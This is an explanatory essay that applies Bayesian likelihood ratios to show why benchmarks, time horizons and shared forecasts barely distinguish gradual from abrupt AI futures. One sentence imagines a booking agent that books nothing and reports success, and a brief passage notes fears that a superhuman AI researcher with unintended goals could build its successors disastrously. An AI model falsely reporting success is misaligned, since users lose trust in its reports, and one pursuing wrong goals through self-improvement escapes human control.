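# Why Near-Term Observations Often Fail to Tell Gradual and Discontinuous AI Futures Apart

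## What the gradual and the abrupt view each expect

Researchers disagree about how quickly artificial intelligence will change the world and whether people and institutions will be able to keep up. On the gradual view, AI's effects unfold over decades, as electricity's did, because adoption, institutions and the need for real-world feedback slow them down, even if the technology itself improves fast. On the abrupt view, the pace of AI progress rises far above its past trend within a few years, once AI systems do most of the work of developing better ones, and change in the rest of the world follows. Both camps look at largely the same evidence: test scores, adoption figures, productivity studies and, lately, data from inside AI companies.

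For example, a chart in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) sorts the company's AI research and development (R&D) work by how far AI had taken it over. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, "leads" 26 percent of that work, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). None of the work had yet reached level 5, the highest level of automation.

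The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed the chart but saw no intelligence explosion in it. In a Substack note of September 2026, he predicted that nothing like a "phase change" would happen even as the line for level 4 climbs toward 100 percent. He cited software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write close to all of their code, yet they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users have benefited. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extrapolated the same chart's trends to a "superhuman AI researcher" in late 2027. They use the term to mean, roughly, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

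Both views predict that the automated share will rise, so a further rise would not count against either. They differ on what remains as the share nears 100 percent. Narayanan thinks people will keep the work that lies between the tasks, which is hard to write down but essential, so automating every task would not automate the process. Lifland and his co-authors treat the rising share as progress toward a research process that no longer needs people.

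### The gradual view

The best-known statement of the gradual view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, and with it the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI moves quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They describe what they consider the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

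Their argument rests on a causal chain with four links. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, that let AI do more. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of people and firms to use the products. Institutional change comes last, as firms reorganize their work and laws and norms adjust. Diffusion usually means the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, but Narayanan and Kapoor often use the word only for the last link. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan says every link has a speed limit. He compares the last link to the electrification of factories, where the gains depended on changes to organizations and business models as well as on the motors.

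Because the links follow one another, speeding up one does not shorten the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a new capability takes two years to invent and another twenty to turn into products, spread, and reshape the firms that use it. Cutting the invention time to zero would only reduce the total from 22 years to 20. A slow step that limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become, is called a bottleneck. Bottlenecks are why someone can accept very rapid gains in capability and still predict slow impact. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) extend this claim even to AI that improves itself, arguing that many of the limits lie outside the AI systems. They say many readers find this thesis almost tautological.

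Inventors also learn what to fix from the people who use their products. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, contrasts AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of training against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers had to put each version on real roads to gather the data for the next one. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the risk of skipping real-world testing. It looked accurate in its developer's own checks but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

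Much therefore depends on how many fields resemble chess and how many resemble driving. Programming looks closer to chess, and people who expect fast progress suggest that an AI with extraordinary skill at programming would have picked up general abilities that carry over to messier fields. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against this on the grounds that many fields leave little room to exceed human performance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because chance plays too large a part. That may be right about elections, but millions of copies of an AI that is only expert-level, working at machine speed, could still change a great deal even if none of them were wiser than the best human.

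### The abrupt view

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain trains its models above all to help with AI research, because whoever automates more of that research moves faster than the competition. The whole scenario depends on this AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems.

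Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for all the time research takes, including the time spent running experiments. It covers progress from better algorithms but not from more computing power. They estimate that algorithms account for about half of current AI progress, so if computing power kept growing as before, a multiplier of 1.5 would raise the overall pace by only about a quarter.

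In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, then rises to 2, and reaches 3 in January 2027 with a new model, Agent-2. So a year's worth of algorithmic progress takes eight months, then six, then four.

A one-time rise in the multiplier to 1.5 would make the trend steeper but still straight. An intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, requires the multiplier to keep rising. If *g* is the pace human researchers would manage on their own and *m* is the multiplier, the actual pace is *m* × *g*. Better AI raises *m*, while *g* tends to fall because researchers find the easy improvements first. Progress accelerates only while *m* grows proportionally faster than *g* shrinks.

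Kokotajlo and colleagues say explicitly that this cannot go on forever. In their example, the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year until the multiplier jumps to 100. It then halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times in all before it levels off. The AIs do years of ordinary research in weeks, then reach the same limits that would have stopped human researchers.

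OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house and uses it for research, so Agent-2 can speed up AI progress without anyone outside the company adopting it. This is the abrupt view's best answer to the argument from slow diffusion, at least for AI progress itself. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AI research has bottlenecks of its own, including the collection of data from people, the real-world interaction that some abilities might require, limits on computing power and money, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. This narrows the disagreement to whether AI research can improve inside a laboratory, as chess programs did, or needs the outside world more than the abrupt view allows.

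The scenario's dates are less certain than its title suggests. Through 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extended straight lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores; only after that does AI-accelerated research bend the lines upward. Over 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. That pace was roughly the median guess, and one up to about five times slower or faster was still plausible. By November 2026 the same group had become more confident. Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo among them, now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they name METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as the largest single reason. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) goes further, using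 the same assessment. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at virtually every intellectual task, within a year. That forecast depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound.

### Four meanings of "discontinuous"

People use "discontinuous" to mean several different things, and the two groups accept some of these kinds of discontinuity and deny others.

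An abrupt change can mean a jump in capability, with this month's systems far better than last month's and nothing in between. Neither group predicts one. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect continuous progress that speeds up. In *AI 2027*, the models improve all the time, and Agent-2 gets an update every day. Kapoor and Narayanan deny that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most kinds of work, marks a threshold at which the properties or effects of AI suddenly change.

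When the growth rate changes, capability rises without a gap, but it starts rising faster and keeps doing so. The central claim of the abrupt view is that there will be a regime change, meaning a lasting change in the process that drives growth, so that the earlier trend no longer predicts what follows. The gradual view is least firm on this point. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, but they say they could be wrong and that self-improvement might then bring "some discontinuities in impact". They also think early warning systems for self-improvement are worth having.

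They concede much less about a sudden economic effect. They point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3 percent and was remarkable because it lasted for decades. As AI takes over some tasks, they expect workers to move to others. Kokotajlo and his co-authors do predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over a decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Yet their scenario for late 2026 is fairly mild, with turmoil among junior programmers, a stock market up 30 percent, and a Defense Department that is slow to buy AI. More recently, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Someone on the gradual side could accept that forecast and still expect jobs to disappear slowly, because the forecast is about what AI will be able to do.

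The last meaning is a sudden loss of human control. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people who fear this fail to distinguish capability (how well a system solves the tasks it gets) from power (how much it can alter its surroundings). People decide how much power to hand over, and businesses have good reasons not to deploy systems they cannot oversee. But Narayanan thinks this arrangement could fail under fully closed-loop self-improvement, and he would rather regulate that than superintelligence. The abrupt camp treats loss of control as a serious danger that depends on what companies do. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the goals they intend, and that using one with the wrong goals to build its successors would be disastrous, so they call for a pause.

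### The main yardsticks

Arguments about capability rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let researchers compare models. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organization, addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one score. Many models have results on several of these benchmarks, so Epoch can use the overlaps to work out which ones are harder and give higher scores to models that do well on them.

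The time horizon is easier to picture but also easier to misread. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, maintains the measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time (or 80 percent of the time, for a stricter version). A two-hour horizon means the model has a 50 percent chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It doesn't mean that the model takes two hours, since it may need only minutes, or that it could do a person's job for that long.

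The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarized the results as showing that some abilities are still growing exponentially while judgment lags behind. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. This did not surprise Kapoor, who had already argued with Narayanan that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. Their example was GPT-4, whose reported place in the top tenth on the bar exam told people very little about whether it could practice law. Someone who holds the abrupt view can read the same update as evidence that the exponential trend has held, and can think the weakness in judgment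 may not last.

### Positions in between

Many people hold neither view. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) splits the abrupt view into three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly yield superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Each prediction combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Williams is inclined to accept the directions but doubt the speeds and scales. On his view, self-improvement would come more slowly, superintelligence would be more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation would take longer. One of his reasons is that changes so large and sudden are rare. He does not consider any of the sceptical arguments decisive, and he thinks collective decisions should allow for the chance that the abrupt view is right.

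Williams readily accepts the evidence of rapid progress in capabilities. Time horizons on certain software tasks have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. The first rate is a little over threefold growth per year, and the second is eight- to sixteenfold. He also notes that in 2022 a group of forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July of that year. Kokotajlo, by contrast, wrote a scenario in 2021 that has held up well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its technical predictions were eerily accurate, but they add that its predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo himself conceded. His record therefore supports the abrupt view on invention but gives it little support on what follows invention.

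Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts the speed on other grounds. He compared projected time horizons with data on the work that AI actually does inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the horizons he derived from ECI scores and METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant factor of 33 is only about five doublings, which amounts to a delay of fifteen to twenty months at three to four months per doubling. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied. If that finding holds up, it is more damaging to the fast forecasts than a constant gap, though four months is a short period for measuring a growth rate.

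## How to measure what an observation tells us

How much a finding like Naam's should change anyone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the abrupt view is true divided by its probability if the gradual view is true. Nothing else about the finding, such as its size or fame, matters for choosing between the two views.

Bayes' rule turns that ratio into a change of opinion. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning a probability divided by the probability of the opposite, so that 50 percent is odds of 1 and 80 percent is odds of 4. If *E* is the observation and the vertical stroke means "given", then

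P(abrupt | *E*) / P(gradual | *E*) = [P(abrupt) / P(gradual)] × [P(*E* | abrupt) / P(*E* | gradual)]

The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Alan Turing used this rule for codebreaking in 1941 at Bletchley Park, where the statistician I. J. Good worked on the same project. Good's *Weight of Evidence* (1985) defines weight of evidence as the logarithm of the ratio, which lets people add up evidence instead of multiplying ratios. Turing measured this weight in decibans, a unit named after the decibel. The weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibans and a ratio of 2 is about 3. Good thought that one deciban, a ratio of 5 to 4, was about the smallest weight human judgment can detect.

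Suppose, using invented numbers, that fast progress on a benchmark has a probability of 0.7 on the abrupt view and 0.6 on the gradual view. The ratio is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, so someone who started at even odds should give the abrupt view 54 percent after seeing fast progress. That shift is about two thirds of a deciban, which is too small to notice on Good's estimate.

If a third group had expected AI to stall and given fast progress a probability of only 0.1, the same result would count against its view by a factor of six or seven. This may be part of why both camps cite the same benchmark gains so confidently. The gains are good evidence against a stall, but they provide almost no evidence about what divides the two camps.

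### Ten benchmarks, one cause

Small weights can add up. Ten independent results, each with a ratio of 1.17, give a combined ratio of about 4.7, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 82 percent. But independence is a demanding condition. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good credits Turing with the rule that the ratios multiply only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each of the two hypotheses. When they aren't, a second result counts only for what it adds once the first is known. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) defines the weight of two results together as the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first.

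Suppose all ten benchmarks depend on one cause, such as better base models. In this example, where the numbers are also invented, the cause is strong this year with probability 0.7 on the abrupt view and 0.6 on the gradual view. Each benchmark rises fast with probability 0.95 if the cause is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. One fast-rising benchmark then has a ratio of 1.12, and all ten together have a ratio of 1.17. A hundred would not raise the ratio further, because we can learn from them only that the cause was strong, and that fact has a ratio of just 1.17.

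Scores on real benchmarks are correlated, so ten benchmarks provide less evidence than ten independent tests would. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) tested 156 language models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) put the share at 79 percent for a snapshot of frontier models. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found that one capability number per model predicts most scores well, though it cites an analysis that found a smaller second component. The analyst called this component "Claudiness", meaning strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and mathematics.

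These studies compare models with one another, whereas Turing's condition concerns whether, on a given view, fast progress on one benchmark makes fast progress on the next more likely. It very probably does, since much of the shared variation presumably comes from newer models doing better at nearly everything. More independent evidence has to come from other sources, such as safety tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, found weak or even negative correlations between capability tests and safety tests. But safety scores can't help distinguish the two views if both predict the same scores.

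The forecast about Olympiad gold came from a 2022 tournament that shows how much this can matter. The organizers collected forecasts from "superforecasters" (people with proven records) and experts in each field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened on four AI questions. The ratios below are calculated from those probabilities.

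| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The ratios multiply to about 65, or 18 decibans, which would be overwhelming evidence if the four results were independent. But language models produced all four, so the true figure is probably much nearer to 4 than to 65. The two groups are also poor stand-ins for the abrupt and gradual views. They were nearly equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, including some on climate technology that the experts got badly wrong. The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk.

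### Each view is a mixture

Each view covers many versions, with different dates and speeds, though the discussion so far has treated it as a single forecast. The probability of an observation under the view as a whole is the average of its probabilities under each version, weighted by how plausible that version was before the observation.

The gradual view's 0.6 in the benchmark example could be an average over different versions of that view. Suppose two thirds of its weight is on versions in which capability rises fast but slow adoption holds back the effects, and these give fast benchmark progress a probability of 0.8. The other third is on versions in which capability itself slows down, and these give it 0.2. The weighted average is 0.6. After we observe fast progress, the slow-adoption versions rise from 67 to 89 percent of the gradual view. The observation is therefore useful for choosing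 among gradual views, but it provides very little evidence about whether to hold one at all.

The same method applies to predictions about dates. Suppose the abrupt view gives a 30 percent chance of a visible break in the trend within a year, and the gradual view gives no chance of one. A quiet year then has a probability of 0.7 on the abrupt view and 1 on the gradual view. If the two views started at even odds, a quiet year shifts the odds to 0.7 to 1, so the abrupt view drops only from 50 percent to about 41. Even if the abrupt view is true, there is a 70 percent chance that the year will be quiet and the evidence will weakly favor the gradual view.

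The evidence from quiet years accumulates. If the abrupt view gives a break a 30 percent chance of coming in the first year, 30 in the second, 20 in the third and 20 later, then two quiet years lower the probability of the view to 29 percent, and three lower it to 17. Each quiet year also makes the remaining dates more likely if the view is right. After one quiet year, for example, the chance of a break in the second year rises from 30 to 43 percent. An advocate who moves the expected date back after a quiet year is therefore following the rule, as long as they also become less confident in the view as a whole. People who mock slipping forecasts often overlook that the date should move, and forecasters can easily forget to lower their confidence in the view.

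Assigning a break zero probability under the gradual view was a simplification. It would mean that a single break refutes the view, and even Narayanan and Kapoor are not that certain. If the probability is 2 percent instead, a quiet year has almost the same effect as before, while a break has a likelihood ratio of 15 and raises the discontinuous view from even odds to 94 percent. Near-term evidence about a break will therefore most likely shift the odds only slightly, with a small chance of a large shift.

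### The price of vagueness

A hypothesis that is compatible with almost any observation is hard to refute, but it also gains little support from the observations that fit it. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) illustrates this with a coin that keeps landing heads. Five heads in a row have a probability of only 1 in 32 if the coin is fair, because a fair coin can produce any sequence, and a probability of 1 if the coin has two heads. The five heads therefore favor the two-headed hypothesis by a ratio of 32 to 1, and the support is this strong because a single tail would have ruled that hypothesis out.

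Statisticians call this quantity the marginal likelihood. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) defines it as the probability of getting the observed data from a model whose adjustable settings are drawn at random from the range thought plausible beforehand. It is the same weighted average as for a mixture, with each setting as one version. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) applies it to the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" fits, but so does a certain cubic formula. A theory of the form "add some whole number" has two settings that must be right, and its probability of producing this sequence is about 1 in 10,000. The cubic theory has four, three of them fractions, and its probability is about 2.5 in a trillion. MacKay treats the two theories as equally probable beforehand, so the simpler one ends up about forty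 million times as probable as the cubic one. This is the Bayesian form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference.

Suppose one forecaster says that AI's time horizon will double every three, four or five months next year, each equally likely, and another gives equal probability to every whole number of months from one to twelve. If the answer is four, the narrow forecast gave it a probability of 1/3 and the broad one gave it 1/12, so the observation favors the narrow forecast by a factor of 4. If the answer is nine, the narrow forecast is ruled out. A narrow forecast therefore does better only when the answer falls within its range. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) illustrates this with three models, each of which spreads a total probability of one over the possible data. The data favor the middle model, because the narrowest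 concentrates its probability in the wrong place and the broadest spreads it too thinly.

The gradual view is vague about how fast capability will rise, and *AI 2027* is vague about the pace of its own scenario. A vague view allows more outcomes, so in principle it should gain less support from any one of them. How much less is hard to say, because the calculation needs a full set of probabilities from before the data came in. MacKay, for example, had to state that his whole numbers could lie anywhere between −50 and 50. Neither *AI as Normal Technology* nor *AI 2027* gives a full distribution. Anyone who fills in the numbers afterwards can choose a spread that suits the result. They can also revise a side assumption to fit it, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem.

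Even an honest attempt can give different answers depending on the units. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that simplicity depends on how one represents a hypothesis. Suppose a forecaster says only that the doubling time will be "anywhere from one to twelve months". Spreading the probability evenly over months gives a 55 percent chance of a doubling time longer than six months, while spreading it evenly over the number of doublings per year gives 9 percent. These probabilities differ by a factor of six, which is larger than most of the ratios in this debate.

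### Surprises and selected evidence

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. Kai Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Hardly anyone expected it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the projected date on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many forecasters don't update their forecasts regularly, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

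An observation that was unlikely under both views can still favor one of them. If such a proof had a probability of 2 percent under the abrupt view and 1 percent under the gradual view, the likelihood ratio is 2, the same as for 80 and 40 percent. But the low probabilities suggest that both views are missing something. Suppose that, on a third view, AI improves extremely fast wherever a computer can check the answer and much more slowly elsewhere. This view starts with a probability of 5 percent, the other two share the rest equally, and the proof had a probability of 20 percent under it. After the proof, the third view has a probability of 41 percent, the abrupt view 39 and the gradual view 20. (All of these numbers are invented.) The largest change is the third view's rise from 5 to 41 percent, which we would miss if we compared only the original two.

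How much an observation tells us also depends on whose forecasts we compare. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open math problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027. Superforecasters, the public and every category of expert gave similar answers, so a success would barely help us decide which of these groups to trust. Individual experts differed more. The most optimistic quarter gave at least a 50 percent chance by 2030 and the least optimistic quarter gave at most 10 percent, so the optimists considered success at least five times as likely.

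All of this assumes that the evidence reaches people unfiltered. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about advanced AI for decades, argues that until the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He says this problem was different because people had named it in advance as the warning sign.

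A small calculation supports his distinction. Suppose there are twenty famous problems, and AI has a 10 percent chance of solving each one this year on the abrupt view and a 5 percent chance on the gradual view, independently of the others. If someone names one problem beforehand and AI solves it, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favor of the abrupt view. If someone waits and announces whichever problem AI solves, the evidence is only that AI solved at least one of the twenty. That has a probability of 88 percent on the abrupt view and 64 percent on the gradual view, so the ratio shrinks to 1.4. If we also learn that the other nineteen remain unsolved, the ratio drops to about 0.7, which favors the gradual view. Good mentions the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which says to use everything one knows. Here, leaving out the unsolved problems changes which view the evidence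 favors. Naming a problem beforehand is also an incomplete test if nobody sets a date, because then no one has to count the years in which it stays unsolved.

### Can a worldview have a likelihood?

Some would call the whole exercise misguided because "gradual" and "abrupt" are worldviews, and worldviews don't come with probabilities. The statistician Herman Rubin raised a version of this objection in the published discussion of Good's paper. He argued that no model is ever exactly right, and that he could not conceivably state his probabilities even in Good's simple example of drawing balls from an urn. A hypothesis can be true only if it is broad enough. Gelman (2011), in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor*, dislikes calculations that give a 60 percent probability that some effect is exactly zero, and would rather estimate the effect's size. For AI, that would mean estimating *how much* AI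 speeds up AI research and treating the two views as regions on one scale. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. If so, people on either side will be bad at judging what the other should have expected.

The objection is right that a figure such as 1.17 is far more precise than anyone's beliefs, but the method doesn't need exact numbers. Good allowed probabilities to be ranges, and thought it was often easier to judge the ratio directly than to judge the two probabilities separately. Suppose we can say only that fast benchmark progress had a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 on the abrupt view and between 0.5 and 0.7 on the gradual view. Then the ratio is between 0.86 and 1.6, and the observation might favor either side. That is still a usable answer, because it means neither side should cite the result as support. To avoid misunderstandings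 between the camps, each can supply its own numbers before the result is in.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports economists' forecasts for the US economy, both overall and assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The forecasts covered labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 percent in January 2025. For 2030, the economists' combined forecasts put the middle 80 percent of the probability between 56.9 and 65.2 percent overall, and between 53.1 and 64.4 percent if AI progress is rapid. A fall to 58 percent would be major news, taking the rate to a level not seen since the 1960s, yet it is well within both ranges. The overlap is somewhat exaggerated because the overall forecast includes some chance of rapid progress. The scenarios also describe what AI can do, which is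 not the same as the abrupt or the gradual view.

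## Searches for near-term questions on which the two sides disagree

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. They met at a closed-door workshop on the automation of AI R&D, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Sayash Kapoor took part, as did Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who belongs to neither team. To their surprise, they found no such predictions. They disagreed greatly about the long run, but their predictions for the next few years mostly overlapped.

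Carlini then drafted an essay on what the camps had in common, and Kapoor, Larsen, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland revised it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The essay is the most direct evidence that the two views predict much the same near future.

The workshop's organizers offer an explanation for the overlap. As Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, tell it, participants with strong opinions fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress toward highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation works:

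- **Explosion.** AI's boost to research starts at perhaps 20 percent and grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, as AI takes over more of the work and soon overcomes each bottleneck.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over more and more of the work here too, but the research yields too little to keep the process compounding.
- **Amdahl's law.** This rule from computer science says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to set the pace. Some research tasks resist automation, so they limit the whole.
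- **Expanding pie.** Researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

These models can look the same at the start. If AI did one sixth of the work instantly, the whole job would take five sixths as long, which is a speed-up of 20 percent under Amdahl's law. The explosion model starts from the same figure, so measuring a 20 percent speed-up gives very little evidence about which model is right.

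Toner and colleagues also found that people in each cluster can explain why evidence against their view will prove temporary. For example, AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame the software tools and predict that performance would soon catch up. The organizers concluded that it would be hard to decide between the clusters in advance using evidence, though they still wanted companies to release much more of it.

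### What the two camps predicted together

Much of the overlap follows from the first point in the Asterisk essay. Both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect that whenever AI automates one part of AI research, another part will hold up the rest, so research will accelerate but "not dramatically so". On this account, the abrupt and gradual views make the same predictions until strong AGI arrives. The *AI 2027* team added, however, that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier.

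The two sides also agree on one observation that would settle the dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. But that is the event in dispute, so it can't serve as an early sign of which side is right.

All six authors expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within the next few years. They thought that by 2027 or 2028 it might do so on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps even on the third version of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. They also thought a single system might manage all this without special tuning for each task.

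The two sides disagree on what saturating these benchmarks would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, so a superhuman score on a test of fixing software bugs doesn't imply that AI can replace software engineers. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They regard a few benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI R&D automation is, including RE-Bench, which consists of AI research engineering tasks.

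The six also agreed that they wouldn't be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might pick an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book a flight to London by accident, while an AI might handle most bookings well but occasionally lose its way on the page, book nothing, and report success. The *AI 2027* team thought engineers would plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expected it to take much longer.

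Finally, they all thought that strong AGI would probably not exist before 2029, and that in early 2029 the world would probably still look basically as it did in 2025, with people employed to do most things and AI unable to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* team agreed to this "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

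The word "probably" can hide a large disagreement. Someone who gives strong AGI a 45 percent chance of arriving before 2029 and someone who gives it 5 percent can both sign a statement that it probably won't. These numbers are invented, since the joint statement gives none. With them, strong AGI arriving by then would produce a likelihood ratio of 9 against the gradual view, while its absence would produce a ratio of 0.55/0.95, or about 0.6, which favors the gradual view only weakly. The two camps may therefore have disagreed more about 2029 than their joint statement suggests, though mostly about an outcome that neither thought likely.

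### How the shared predictions have fared

The prediction about benchmarks has held up well. When ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI, launched the third version in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, which is closer to what the six authors meant when they ruled out special tuning. Even a rise from under 1 percent to 70 percent in eight months is very fast.

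Saturation is poor evidence for either view, because both camps had said in the same words that it was possible by 2027 or 2028, and both had explained beforehand why it would fit their view. Bad news about capability is also poor evidence. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers nudged toward the normal-technology view by the disappointment might not have understood that view.

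The prediction about science has done much worse. In September 2026 AI produced a computer-checked proof that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Williams notes that others have since verified it independently. The six authors were describing a world in early 2029 that still looked much like 2025, but AI was already solving some of the most famous problems in mathematics in 2026. The prediction might still be correct as worded if mathematics doesn't count as science, or if Alpöge's part in the work means the AI didn't make the discovery independently.

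The abrupt camp may have been less wrong, since it had only barely agreed to the description of 2029 and so presumably gave more weight to early discoveries. Defenders of the gradual view can reply that mathematics is more like chess than driving, because a computer can check a proof. That is reasonable, but the reply would be stronger if Kapoor and Narayanan had made an exception for mathematics in the joint essay.

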